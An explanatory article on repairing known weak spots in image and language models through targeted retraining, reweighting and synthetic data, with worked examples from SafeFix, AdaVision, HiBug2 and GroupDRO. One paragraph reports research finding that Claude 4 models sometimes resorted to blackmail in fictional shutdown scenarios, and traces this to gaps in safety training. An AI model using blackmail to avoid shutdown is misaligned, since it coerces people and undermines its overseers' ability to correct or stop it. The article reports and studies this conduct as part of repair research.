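# Repairing Known Weak Spots in AI Models with Targeted Retraining and Synthetic Data

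## What a weak spot is and what counts as a repair

Targeted retraining repairs a machine-learning model after tests have shown where it fails. Developers collect examples of the failure, or generate them with a second model, and then train the first model again with those examples added or given more weight. The method applies to image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label, and to language models, which take a text and continue it. Both consist of many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes these in small steps until the model's outputs on a set of examples come close to the desired ones. Nobody writes the rules of such a model by hand, so developers can't look up a faulty line and correct it. They usually change the training examples instead.

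A weak spot is a describable set of inputs or situations on which a model fails clearly more often than elsewhere. A description such as "faces with red hair" lets a developer know what data to collect more of, which a scattered list of errors does not.

### Slices, and when a slice counts as weak

For image models the usual unit is the slice, a subset of a dataset whose members share stated attributes. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFix*, a repair method for image classifiers, write this out formally. Every image $x$ has attributes $a_1, a_2, \dots$ such as hair colour or facial expression, and a slice is the set of images that match certain values of some of them:

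$$S = \{x \mid a_1(x) = v_1, \dots, a_k(x) = v_k\}$$

Slice accuracy is the share of images in $S$ that the model labels correctly. The slice counts as weak if

$$\mathrm{Acc}(S) < \mathrm{Acc}(D) - \epsilon$$

where $D$ is the whole evaluation set and $\epsilon$ is a margin that the developer picks. In their illustration, people with red hair make up 3% of a set of photographs, and the model is right on 60% of them against 85% overall. With any margin under 25 points, red hair is a weak slice. If yellow hair is also rare but the model does well on it, there is nothing to repair.

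*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which searches for weak slices and describes them in words, compares the slice with the rest of the data instead of the whole dataset and sets the margin at 10 points. For small slices, the choice of comparison hardly matters. In the red-hair case, the figure for the rest of the data would be 85.8%.

For language models, the examples in a weak spot usually share a skill rather than a visible attribute such as hair colour. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts a benchmark's questions into a tree of increasingly narrow skills and scores the model at each branch. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the questions about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those that apply trigonometry to geometric figures, a gap that a single mathematics score would hide.

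Accuracy measured on a small slice is noisy. If a model's true accuracy on some skill is 60% and the test has 30 questions on it, the measured figure will typically be off by about nine points through luck alone. Zeng and colleagues therefore flag a skill only when a binomial test puts its accuracy significantly below a threshold, though they don't correct for running many such tests on one tree. *CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a repair method for language models that grades each answer against a list of explicit criteria, ignores any skill with 30 criteria or fewer. Neither precaution fully solves the problem, because bad luck probably lowered the score of a slice chosen for scoring lowest, and that slice will tend to score better on fresh questions even without a repair.

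### Why the model fails there

The same 60% can have different causes, and the right remedy depends on which it is. The simplest cause is a shortage of examples. Eyuboglu and colleagues surveyed published failures and found that rare subgroups were one common type; photographs taken at night are an example. Adding more examples of the same kind is a sensible remedy in these cases.

More training examples of the same kind are a poor remedy if the model relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not reliably in use. Eyuboglu and colleagues describe models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays partly by looking for a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment. Such a model often misses patients who have no drain yet, who most need the diagnosis. Adding more collapsed lungs with drains would only strengthen the model's reliance on the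 drain. The training data needs collapsed lungs without drains and healthy lungs with them, so that the drain is a less reliable clue to the diagnosis.

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains why models pick up shortcuts, using the example of a classifier that has to tell landbirds from waterbirds and ends up relying on the background. The training data contains only pictures and labels, with no information about what makes a bird a waterbird, so a model that uses the water scores nearly as well as one that uses the bird. The model tends to rely on the background if it is easier to learn or less noisy. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds really do spend more time on water) from those created by careless sampling, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Better sampling can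 remove the signature correlation but not the background one, which would also appear in a random sample of bird photographs.

Wrong labels are a third possibility. If annotators systematically mislabel one subgroup, more examples from them will teach the model the same mistake, and the measured accuracy for that subgroup will be unreliable. Zeng and colleagues found a similar problem when they looked for weaknesses of GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. GPT-4 ranked well below much smaller models on a skill related to ethical and inclusive communication. Many of the requests in that category were toxic, and voters had preferred the models that complied, so retraining GPT-4 on those votes would have taught it to comply too.

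When a model lacks an ability, the description of the slice may be too coarse to act on. Gupta and colleagues point out that a low mathematics score can come from choosing the wrong equation, making arithmetic errors, skipping a step or leaving out units. Because practice in arithmetic doesn't help a model that chooses the wrong equation, they grade individual criteria rather than whole answers.

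The last cause applies only to models with safety training, which teaches a model to avoid harmful behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional test scenarios where they faced a shutdown. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, rather than some part of training accidentally rewarding such behaviour. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of chat conversations, while the test scenarios had the model acting on its own with software tools. They think that, because safety training had not covered this situation, the model fell back on what it had learned from its initial training text, including fiction about misbehaving AIs. They favour broader coverage and training on the reasons for good conduct, because training on examples that closely copy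 the test may stop the behaviour there without fixing its cause.

These causes overlap. Collapsed lungs without drains are rare in the data, and a model that relies on a shortcut also fails on them. Developers can't distinguish the two causes from slice accuracy alone, so if they respond to a low score by adding data without investigating further, they are guessing at the cause.

### The repair loop

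A repair begins with a description of the failure, which may come from a person who has read the errors or from a slice-discovery system such as Domino. Next, the developer obtains examples that fit the description. These can be real or synthetic, meaning produced by a model (the generator). A person or model, called the validator, then accepts or rejects each example, since an image generator prompted for a sad, dark-skinned woman with red hair may well return a man with black hair. The developer then trains the model on the accepted examples, tests it, and repeats the process if the weakness persists.

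Xu and colleagues run this loop on photographs of faces. They use a generator to change only the relevant attributes in existing training images (for example, from black hair and a happy expression to red hair and a sad one), keep the label, and use a second model to check whether the picture shows what it should. Gupta and colleagues run it on text. For every weak skill, they generate 40 prompts, discard near-duplicates, have a stronger "teacher" model write the answers, and train on about 1,000 of the resulting pairs.

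A model can be retrained from scratch or fine-tuned. Training from scratch starts with new, usually random parameters and goes through the whole dataset again with the new examples included. Fine-tuning continues from the finished model's parameters on a smaller, selected dataset. It takes far less compute and is often the only practical option for large language models, but it can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new data. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) reports an extreme case in which a reading-comprehension model fell from 84.58% exact answers on ordinary questions to 3.82% after fine-tuning on targeted test cases alone. Training on a mixture of ordinary and targeted data gave 85.45%.

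Retraining from scratch avoids that problem but can break cases the old model got right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) explains that two runs with the same design and data can end at very different parameters, with about the same number of errors but on different cases. *NeuRecover* (2022) reports this as a "shuffling effect" of retraining, in which many cases improve and many others break at the same time, even within a single label.

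A meaningful test requires splitting the data into separate parts. The model learns from the training data, and the developer uses the validation data to choose between versions of the repair, such as versions with different learning rates or amounts of synthetic data. The developer uses the held-out test data for neither purpose. Published work doesn't always test on held-out data. Xu and colleagues find their weak slices in a validation set and then measure the improvement on that same set, so some of the gain may only reflect that those slices had scored badly by chance. Gupta and colleagues are stricter. They diagnose the model on one dataset of legal and financial questions and report results on 13 other benchmarks.

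### Four questions for any repair

Even a clean held-out test can leave a good deal open, because "the model is fixed" can mean several things. It helps to ask:

1. Are the known failures fixed?
2. Are new cases of the same kind fixed?
3. Are different cases with the same cause fixed?
4. What got worse?

For the X-ray model, the known failures are the scans without drains used in the retraining, and new cases of the same kind are scans of other patients without drains. The third question is about the cause, which was that the model relied on traces of treatment instead of the lung. If it now ignores drains but relies on some other hospital equipment, it passes the first two questions and fails the third. The fourth question covers all the scans the model used to read correctly.

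Most of these questions appear in earlier work on repair. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses a repair set, a "generalization set" of similar but new cases, and a "drawdown set" of dissimilar ones. It compares accuracy before and after the repair, measuring the gain on the generalization set and the loss on the drawdown set. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) adds that side effects can undo an earlier repair, so a developer can end up fixing the same problems repeatedly.

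Neither scheme has a separate place for the third question. Luz de Araujo and Roth come closest to supplying one. They worked with suites of small language tests, each checking one function, and grouped the functions into broader classes such as negation or fairness. They trained models on some functions and tested them on others, then did the same with whole classes left out of training. To show why this matters, they describe a test in which changing "Mary" to "Maria" should not change the sentiment that a model assigns to a sentence. The suite has no such test for the names of organisations, so a model could learn to ignore changes to people's names and still make mistakes when an organisation's name changes. In all three tasks they studied, average scores were lower for unseen functions than for new cases of trained ones, and lower again for unseen classes. Cases from unseen functions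 and classes are called out-of-distribution because they differ in kind from the training examples.

### When a successful repair makes the model worse

The fourth question needs two more terms. A regression is something the model did correctly before the repair and does worse after it. A negative flip is a single case that was right before and is wrong after; *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) calls the welcome reverse a positive flip. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the negative flip rate as the share of previously correct cases that go wrong:

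$$\mathrm{NFR} = \Pr[\text{new model wrong} \mid \text{old model right}]$$

A very small rate of new errors elsewhere can outweigh a large repair. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 cases form the weak slice, and retraining raises accuracy on the slice from 60% to 85%. The model now gets 250 more of those cases right. Suppose also that it was right on 90% of the other 99,000 cases, and that retraining flips 0.5% of those 99,000 from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. The model then loses 495 correct answers outside the slice, so it gets 245 fewer cases right overall.

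| | Cases | Correct before | Correct after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak slice | 1,000 | 600 | 850 | +250 |
| All other cases | 99,000 | 89,100 | 88,605 | −495 |
| Total | 100,000 | 89,700 | 89,455 | −245 |

The repair corrects 250 cases but introduces 495 new errors, so overall accuracy drops from 89.7% to about 89.5%. It would break even at a flip rate of only 0.25% on the other cases. The loss is easy to miss because a random test of 1,000 cases would contain about five of the new errors and two or three of the new successes.

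Is 0.5% realistic? *Positive-Congruent Training* found that when image classifiers are updated, the negative flip rate is often of the same order as the gain in accuracy. Sheng and Lu studied six updates of small open language models, five of which were between versions of comparable strength. Each of those five raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points, but on a set of 164 programming problems, the new version failed 10 to 17 (6% to 10%) that the older version had solved. A new version changes much more than a narrow repair does, so these rates are probably too high for most targeted retraining, but 0.5% is far below them.

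The repaired model in the table makes more errors in total, but whether it is worse depends on how much harm each error does. If a mistake in the weak slice does more than about twice the harm of a mistake elsewhere, as a missed collapsed lung well might, the repair is still worthwhile. A developer can judge this only after counting the errors in both columns.

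## Retraining on real examples of the failure

A developer who repairs a model with real data can collect more examples of the failure or give more weight to those already in the training set. Collecting suits cases where the training set has too few such examples. Reweighting is cheaper because it needs no new data. The best-known reweighting methods differ mainly in how they choose which examples to favour.

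### Collecting examples that match the description

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) presented AdaVision, a tool that helps people find an image model's failures and collect them for repair. A user types a description such as "banana on kitchen countertop". The tool searches LAION-5B, a collection of five billion web images, using CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a text. The user marks some results as right, wrong or off-topic, and the next search favours pictures that resemble both the description and the failures found so far. After a few rounds, the user has a more precise description and a set of real failures.

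The description matters because it determines which pictures the developer collects. The slice-discovery system Domino, for example, captioned one group of errors "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom". When Gao and colleagues found new pictures that matched this caption, the model failed on only 10% of them, so about nine in ten pictures a developer collected this way would be ones the model already handled. On average, the model failed on 28% of new pictures that matched AdaVision's descriptions and on 7% to 9% of those that matched Domino's usable captions.

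The researchers fine-tuned a large classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They used 20 pictures for each of 30 weak spots, 600 in total, across six categories (bananas, brooms, candles, lemons, sandals and wine bottles). For comparison, they fine-tuned a second copy on 600 pictures from the same web collection that matched only a plain description, such as "an image of banana". Accuracy on new pictures of the 30 weak spots rose from 72.6% to 91.2% with the targeted pictures and to 82.5% with the comparison pictures.

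More than half of the improvement (9.9 of 18.6 points) therefore required no knowledge of where the model failed. Web pictures of bananas, for example, may differ from ImageNet's, or the extra training may have made the model more likely to answer with one of the six category names. The other 8.7 points came from targeting the weak spots. The gain also held for another image source, with accuracy on Google Images pictures of the same weak spots rising from 76.7% to 90.6%. Accuracy also rose from 61.0% to 74.7% on 12 other weak spots in the same six categories, such as curling brooms and bananas in fruit salad.

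### Does this harm what the model already handled?

Xu and colleagues object that fine-tuning on retrieved failures, as AdaVision does, can make a model worse on images it used to get right. They don't measure this effect in their main text, and the figures that Gao and colleagues report are mostly evidence against it. ImageNet accuracy was 88.4% both before and after the repair.

Gao and colleagues also tested the repaired model on topics where a careless repair would probably do the most damage. For example, a model retrained on many pictures of bananas on kitchen countertops might start to mislabel other kitchen pictures as bananas, so they included microwaves in kitchens. Average accuracy on this and 18 similar control topics was 91.3% before the repair. Afterwards it was 91.9% according to the main results and 91.2% according to an appendix table. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy,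 but neither number suggests real harm.

The objection still has some merit. Gao and colleagues chose a small learning rate and only five training steps because, in early experiments, these settings reduced accuracy on ordinary images only slightly. Heavier training presumably reduced it more. They also warn that smaller models may forget more, and suggest mixing in ordinary data to prevent this. Even if average accuracy stays constant, there may be negative flips, where the retrained model gets examples wrong that the original got right.

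A smaller model did suffer the kind of damage that Xu and colleagues describe. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) built a system that uses a GPT model to tag pictures with attributes such as colour, pose and background, then computes a model's accuracy on combinations of tags. They applied it to ResNet18, a small classifier that sorted pictures into five kinds of bear, including teddy bears. The classifier was 50.0% accurate on white, sitting teddy bears, one of its weak slices. They fine-tuned it on 20 pictures of such bears for 20 passes, with no other data mixed in.

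Accuracy on the slice rose to 87.5%. On weak slices that shared one of its tags, accuracy rose slightly, from 84.0% to 86.2%, but on data that shared none it fell from 82.9% to 79.1%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning the model adapted too closely to its 20 training pictures. The result comes from a single run on a single slice, but a drop of nearly four points is large enough to take seriously.

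### Targeted pictures against random ones

The main repair experiment in *HiBug2* compared targeted selection with random selection. For the bears, Chen and colleagues gathered 5,000 pictures through web search engines, set aside 250 for testing and used the rest as a pool. The system tagged the pool and picked 500 pictures, starting with those from the slices with the lowest accuracy. The comparison model got 500 random pictures from the same pool. This time they trained on the new pictures together with the original training data, a method called replay that is meant to prevent forgetting. They ran similar comparisons for locating the joints of a human body and for drawing boxes around cars and pedestrians. The scores below are averages over five runs, on a scale from 0 to 100.

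| Task | Images added | Before | Random selection | Worst slices first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of bear | 500 | 78.0 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| Body joints | about 1,240 | 82.2 | 82.9 | 83.9 |
| Cars and pedestrians | 500 | 65.1 | 65.5 | 68.3 |

For the bears, random pictures accounted for 3.7 of the 5.9 points gained. Targeting added the other 2.2, which is five or six bears on a test of 250 pictures. An accuracy of 84% on a test of that size has a standard error of about 2.3 points. Comparing two models on the same pictures is somewhat more precise, but the advantage of targeting could still be luck. Averaging over five training runs doesn't help if the 250 pictures happen to favour one method.

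The result for cars and pedestrians is more persuasive in one respect, because random pictures barely helped there and targeted ones added 3.2 points. Random pictures may have helped the bear classifier more because it had trained on only 2,500 pictures, so almost any new one was useful. The detector had already trained on a large general collection and 1,000 street scenes, so another random street scene probably added little. If that's right, targeting matters most for models that already have plenty of ordinary data. However, the table gives only overall scores, so it doesn't show how much the weak slices improved.

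### Making existing examples count for more

Training lowers a loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the right answer. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. A weighted loss multiplies each example's share by a weight $w_i$:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the output of the model with parameters $\theta$ on example $x_i$, $y_i$ is the correct answer and $\ell$ is the loss on that example. Suppose 30 of 1,000 photographs show people with red hair. With equal weights, they make up 3% of the total weight. If each gets a weight of 10 and every other photograph keeps a weight of 1, they make up 300 of 1,270, or about 24%. Showing the model each of these 30 photographs ten times as often, which is called oversampling, has the same effect on average.

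The weights add no information, so the model still has only 30 red-haired people to learn from. Large models can also memorise them. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that models with very many parameters may memorise the training examples that contradict a shortcut instead of learning the relevant features. Once a model has memorised an example, its loss there is close to zero, so weighting that example ten times as heavily still adds almost nothing to the total loss.

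Just Train Twice, which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues published in 2021, is a way to choose the weights without knowing the slices. It works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary model, but only briefly.
2. List the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a new model from the start, with the listed examples weighted more heavily.

After a short training, the bird classifier that relies on the background probably labels most birds on land as landbirds. Its list of errors will then contain many waterbirds on land, which are the examples the second model needs. The first training has to be short because a fully trained model may have memorised those birds, leaving no errors to list. One weakness of the method is that wrongly labelled pictures also end up on the list, so the second model is trained on their wrong labels with extra weight.

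GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), from Sagawa, Koh and colleagues in 2020, starts from known groups instead, such as waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. It replaces the average with the worst case:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$. In practice, the algorithm gives every group a weight $q_g$ and raises the weights of groups with a high loss after each step:

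$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}}$$

The model then takes a step to reduce $\sum_g q_g L_g$. $\eta$ sets how fast the group weights react. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and one group's loss stays one point above another's, the ratio of their weights grows by about 10.5% per step, and after 20 steps the worse group counts about 7.4 times as much as the other. As the model improves on the worse group, that group's loss falls and the weights stop drifting apart. Memorisation is a problem here too, and Sagawa and colleagues needed strong regularisation (a penalty on large parameters, or stopping the training early) before the method worked well on large networks.

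Deep feature reweighting, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson published in 2023, changes much less of the model. In an image classifier, the earlier layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer combines them into an answer. They argued that a network that relies on backgrounds has often learned useful features of the birds too, but its last layer gives them too little weight. They therefore retrain only the last layer, using a small set with equally many pictures from each group, so that the background no longer predicts the label. This takes very little computing, but it can't help if the network never learned the relevant features.

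All of these methods need the correct answer for each training example. They differ in how many slice or group labels they need on top of that:

| Method | Which examples need a slice or group label | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting new examples | The new ones | A model with added training data |
| Weighted loss | All training examples | A retrained model |
| Just Train Twice | A validation set, to choose the weight and the length of the first training | The second of two models |
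| GroupDRO | All training examples, and a validation set | A model trained for its worst group |
| Deep feature reweighting | A small balanced set | The old network with a new last layer |

### Recent repairs with the older methods

Recent systems often keep these training methods and automate the labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, did this for object detection, where a model finds objects in a picture and draws boxes around them. Their system proposes failure descriptions in plain language and uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about a picture, to score how well each object fits. One confirmed description was "bicycle partially occluded by a person". They scored 3,252 training pictures containing bicycles, flagged those with a very likely match, and fine-tuned a detector with GroupDRO, treating each combination of object type and flag as a group.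 As a baseline, they fine-tuned the same detector on the same pictures without special weights.

Mean average precision, which rewards a detector for finding objects and penalises false alarms, was 27.2 out of 100 for bicycles before any repair, 28.6 after plain fine-tuning and 33.6 with GroupDRO, averaged over three runs. GroupDRO also used a learning rate five times as high as the baseline's, so some of the five-point difference between it and plain fine-tuning may come from the learning rate rather than the reweighting.

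The settings also suggest that the algorithm hardly shifted weight toward the worst group during training. Zhang and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.00001 and trained for ten passes in batches of 16, or about 2,030 steps. Even if one group's loss stayed a full point above another's throughout, its weight would end up only 2% higher. However, the algorithm started all groups at equal weight regardless of size, which strongly favours rare groups, much like a weighted loss with fixed weights. The results cover all bicycles together, with no separate figures for partly hidden ones and no scores for other objects, so they don't show whether the weak slice improved or whether the detector got worse at finding people.

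Their second experiment provides better evidence of the value of a good description. They applied a version of deep feature reweighting to two image classifiers that relied on shortcuts. One was the bird classifier, and the other recognised blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, partly by the person's gender. They retrained only the last layers, on the pictures that matched the discovered failure slices most and least closely, and measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. With the same repair procedure, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 88.2% using their own slices, 82.7% using Domino's, and only 60.0% using those of FACTS, another slice-discovery method. On the birds, the three sets of slices gave between 88.9% and 90.4%, which is within the variation between runs.

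Even with perfect labels, rebalancing may not be enough. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) tested rebalancing on medical images, including chest X-rays in which the training data linked fluid around the lungs to the patient's sex. They oversampled the rare combinations of diagnosis and sex. The best models also used a modified network that stored information about diagnosis and sex in separate parts of its internal representation. These models resisted the shortcut better than those that had only the rebalanced data.

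### A small dose as a test of the cause

Fine-tuning on real failures can also help a developer find out why a model fails, before any large repair. Liu, Schwartz and Smith proposed this for language models in 2019 and called it inoculation by fine-tuning. They worked with challenge sets, collections of difficult cases that researchers had written to expose weaknesses. They fine-tuned a model on a small number of examples from such a set and then tested it on new challenge cases and on the original test. Three results are possible, and each suggests a different cause:

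- The gap closes and the original score holds. The model was able to learn these cases, but its training data had hardly contained any. More data of this kind is a sensible repair.
- The gap stays. The model can't learn the skill from these examples, perhaps because its design doesn't suit the task or the cases are very hard. Collecting thousands more would probably be a waste.
- The original score drops. The challenge set conflicts with the original data in some way, for example because its annotators followed other rules or because one answer is much more common in it. The developer should inspect the labels before training on more of them.

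Retraining on a small number of examples from challenge sets for language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and reading comprehension made some sets no longer difficult, while others stayed hard. The low scores before retraining had not distinguished the two kinds of set.

By this test, AdaVision's weak spots belong to the first kind. Retraining on twenty pictures of each was enough to raise accuracy on them above the model's ImageNet average, and the ImageNet score didn't change. The teddy bears look like the third kind because accuracy elsewhere dropped, but nothing suggests that their labels were wrong. The drop more likely came from making twenty passes over 20 similar pictures. A drop in the original score is therefore evidence of a problem with the data only if the training was gentle, so it makes sense to repeat the test with a lower learning rate before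 drawing that conclusion. A closed gap is ambiguous too, because the model may have learned a new shortcut that happens to work on the challenge set.

### When real examples are the better choice

Real examples are usually better than synthetic ones if the developer can find and label enough of them. They contain the details that make the case hard, including details that a generator may leave out because nobody thought to describe them.

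Real examples of a failure are easiest to find for everyday objects. Gao and colleagues expect AdaVision's retrieval to work less well for biomedical and satellite images, which are scarce in web collections, and for complicated descriptions that involve relations between several objects. Labelling can also be a bottleneck. AdaVision users only mark each answer as right or wrong, which is enough for a classifier because anyone who searched for bananas knows the correct label. But someone also has to draw the boxes to repair a detector, or write the captions to repair a captioning model.

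Some cases are too dangerous to stage, such as a child running in front of a car. Others are private. A hospital may be able to retrain a model on its own patients' scans but not share them, so outsiders cannot reuse the data or check the repair. The body-joint result in *HiBug2* has this limitation because Chen and colleagues used a private set of pictures, mostly from rehabilitation exercises.

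The most common obstacle is that some combinations of attributes are rare. Xu and colleagues count an attribute as rare if it occurs in fewer than 5% of pictures. One of the slices they wanted to repair combined three rare attributes: red hair, brown skin and a sad expression. If each occurred independently in 5% of pictures, one picture in 8,000 would show all three, and their training set of 80,000 faces would contain about ten. Giving those ten faces more weight in training would not make them a varied sample.

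## Generating images of the cases a model gets wrong

A developer who can't find enough photographs of a rare combination, such as red hair, brown skin and a sad expression, can use an image generator to make some. The simplest way is to describe the missing case in words and let the generator draw it from scratch. In SafeFix, Xu and colleagues start from real training photographs instead and try to change only the rare attributes.

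### How the generators work

The generators in this section are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. Training mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into a real picture $x_0$. At step $t$ the mixture is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises, so almost nothing of the picture remains at the last step. The model estimates the noise in the mixture, and training reduces the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time. A text-to-image model also receives a description, which steers every step. The process can start partway too, from a real picture with some noise mixed in, and the less noise there is, the more of the original survives.

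Most of the experiments below use Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model from 2022. SafeFix combines it with ControlNet, an add-on that lets the developer supply an outline drawing along with the text prompt.

### SafeFix, step by step

1. **Find the rare, weak attributes.** A language model proposes attributes such as hair colour, and a vision-language model assigns a value to each picture. Xu and colleagues flag a value if fewer than 5% of pictures have it and the classifier's accuracy on those pictures is more than one point below its overall accuracy.
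2. **Edit real training images.** An edge detector traces soft outlines of a photograph. Stable Diffusion paints a new picture within them, following a prompt that asks for vibrant red hair, brown skin and a sad emotion. The new picture keeps the old label.
3. **Reject failed edits.** A second vision-language model answers yes-or-no questions about each picture: does this person have brown skin, is this person wearing lipstick? A picture stays only if every edited attribute is present and the label still holds.
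4. **Retrain.** The developer adds the accepted pictures to the original training set and trains the classifier on everything.

The check on the label matters because the classifier had to tell whether a person was wearing lipstick, and outlines carry little information about colour. According to Xu and colleagues, more than 98% of the edits preserved the label. Errors in the attributes were more common. In one case the generator turned the background red instead of the hair, and in another it made a leather barber's chair pink but didn't change the leather to fabric. About 70% of the edited faces and just over 80% of the edited objects passed every question. Generating 1,000 pictures took about an hour on one data-centre graphics processor, and checking them took ten minutes.

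Sadness was the hardest attribute to verify. One validator accepted about 80% of the sad faces, and another accepted more than 95%. If both judged the same pictures, they disagreed on about 15% or more of them, and one validator was wrong each time.

### How much did it repair?

In the experiment, ResNet-18 was right on 89.0% of red-haired faces and 90.7% of all faces, a much smaller gap than the 60% against 85% in the red-hair illustration. After Xu and colleagues added 1,000 edited pictures showing red hair, brown skin and sadness, overall accuracy rose from 90.68% to 91.69%. With 10,000 pictures it reached 91.71%, so nearly all of the benefit came from the first thousand.

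A second experiment used ImageNet10, a set of ten kinds of object such as backpacks and desks. The weak attributes were pink colour and fabric texture, and the experiment added 100 edited pictures to 10,400 real ones. Accuracy on fabric objects rose from 65.85% to 75.61%, a large gain for so little data. But these percentages fit only a small set of 41, 82 or 123 fabric pictures, so the model classified just 4, 8 or 12 more of them correctly.

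| ImageNet10 validation set | Pictures | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Extra correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pink objects | 103 | 69.90% | 74.76% | 5 |
| Fabric objects | 41, 82 or 123 | 65.85% | 75.61% | 4, 8 or 12 |
| All objects | 2,600 | 71.81% | 74.08% | 59 |

Xu and colleagues argue that the improvement is concentrated on the weak spots they targeted, and in percentage points both slices did gain more than the average. But most of the extra correct answers were outside the targeted slices. At least 42 of the 59 were for objects that are neither pink nor made of fabric. With 10,000 added pictures, the face classifier got 206 more faces right, of which only eight or nine had red hair.

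So SafeFix seems to work partly by improving the classifier beyond the cases it targets. A pink copy of a black backpack may teach the classifier to attend to shape for backpacks of any colour. Some of the gain could also be chance, since the paper reports no repeated runs and overall accuracy was a point lower with 500 edited objects than with 100.

The number of weak slices fell from 10 to 4 on the faces and from 13 to 7 on the objects. These counts may not be reliable, because they depend on a one-point margin, which is smaller than the standard error of about 1.2 points for accuracy on the 621 red-haired faces. The paper also gives the starting accuracy for red hair as 89.0% in one place and 90.0% in another, and only the lower figure would count as weak. Reusing the validation set to score the repair probably makes the result look better than it is.

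Combining the three attributes did reduce the number of weak slices. Four remained, compared with seven when Xu and colleagues generated only sad faces. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91.69% for the combination and 91.68% for sadness alone, so it would not have shown the benefit.

### Edited photographs against text prompts

The main comparison is with HiBug, a system that Chen, Li and Xu published in 2023. HiBug also finds weak attributes, but it fills them into a sentence, such as a photo of a woman with red hair and brown skin who looks sad, and gives only that sentence to the generator. Xu and colleagues tested each combination of editing and checking on the faces, where the classifier's accuracy without any generated images was 90.68%:

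| Source of the generated images | 1,000 added | 5,000 added | 10,000 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt, no validator (HiBug) | 90.93 | 90.87 | 90.76 |
| Text prompt, with validator | 91.15 | 90.73 | 91.35 |
| Edited photographs, no validator | 91.35 | 91.32 | 91.54 |
| Edited photographs, with validator (SafeFix) | 91.69 | 91.38 | 91.71 |

Editing images improved accuracy more than checking them with a validator. Without a validator, editing added 0.4 to 0.8 points over text prompts. Validating the edited images added only another 0.06 to 0.34 points, and validating images made from text prompts once lowered accuracy slightly. The validator may have helped so little because most edits were already good enough, but a validator with systematic errors could do more harm than these averages suggest.

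Editing probably works better partly because the edited pictures stay closer to the real data. For the pink fabric objects, Xu and colleagues measured the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the overall statistics of two sets of pictures and is lower when they are more alike. The distance from the real pictures was 0.15 for the edited pictures and 0.24 for the prompted ones. The edited pictures were also somewhat less varied.

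Xu and colleagues tested whether it matters if the generated case was already a weak spot, using a classifier with the architecture of CLIP. Yellow hair and red hair were both rare, but this model was weak only on yellow hair. Adding yellow-haired faces raised accuracy on yellow hair by 5.14 points, while adding red-haired faces lowered accuracy on red hair by 0.81 points. They take this as a warning against generating data without a diagnosis. The advice is sensible, but the drop amounts to five of 621 pictures, and a second training run might well have erased it. The result suggests that generated pictures of a case may not help with that case, but it is weaker evidence that they do harm.

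### A tench in a hand

Chegini and Feizi (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation*, prompted from text as well, but aimed at unusual backgrounds. Their example is the tench, a freshwater fish that classifiers tended to misread when a person was holding it. They repaired ImageNet classifiers as follows:

1. Collect the classifier's errors on 30,000 labelled pictures and split them into a seed half and a held-out half.
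2. Ask ChatGPT for backgrounds in which each kind of object rarely appears.
3. Have CLIP pick the background from that list that best matches each failed picture in the seed half.
4. Generate pictures of the most frequent combinations, with prompts such as "tench in a hand".
5. Retrain only the last layer, on 30 real pictures per category plus the generated ones.

The retraining minimises $L_{\text{real}} + \lambda L_{\text{generated}}$ with $\lambda = 0.5$, so the loss on generated images counts half as much as the loss on real ones.

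After repair, ResNet-50, a mid-sized classifier, got 27.2% of the held-out failures right. It got only 10.7% right when Chegini and Feizi generated pictures from the category name alone, so using the background helped. Across the models they repaired, the gain ranged from 12.7% to 28.2%. The pictures also helped with related models, since a set made from the failures of just one ResNet corrected 21.1% of ResNet-50's held-out failures.

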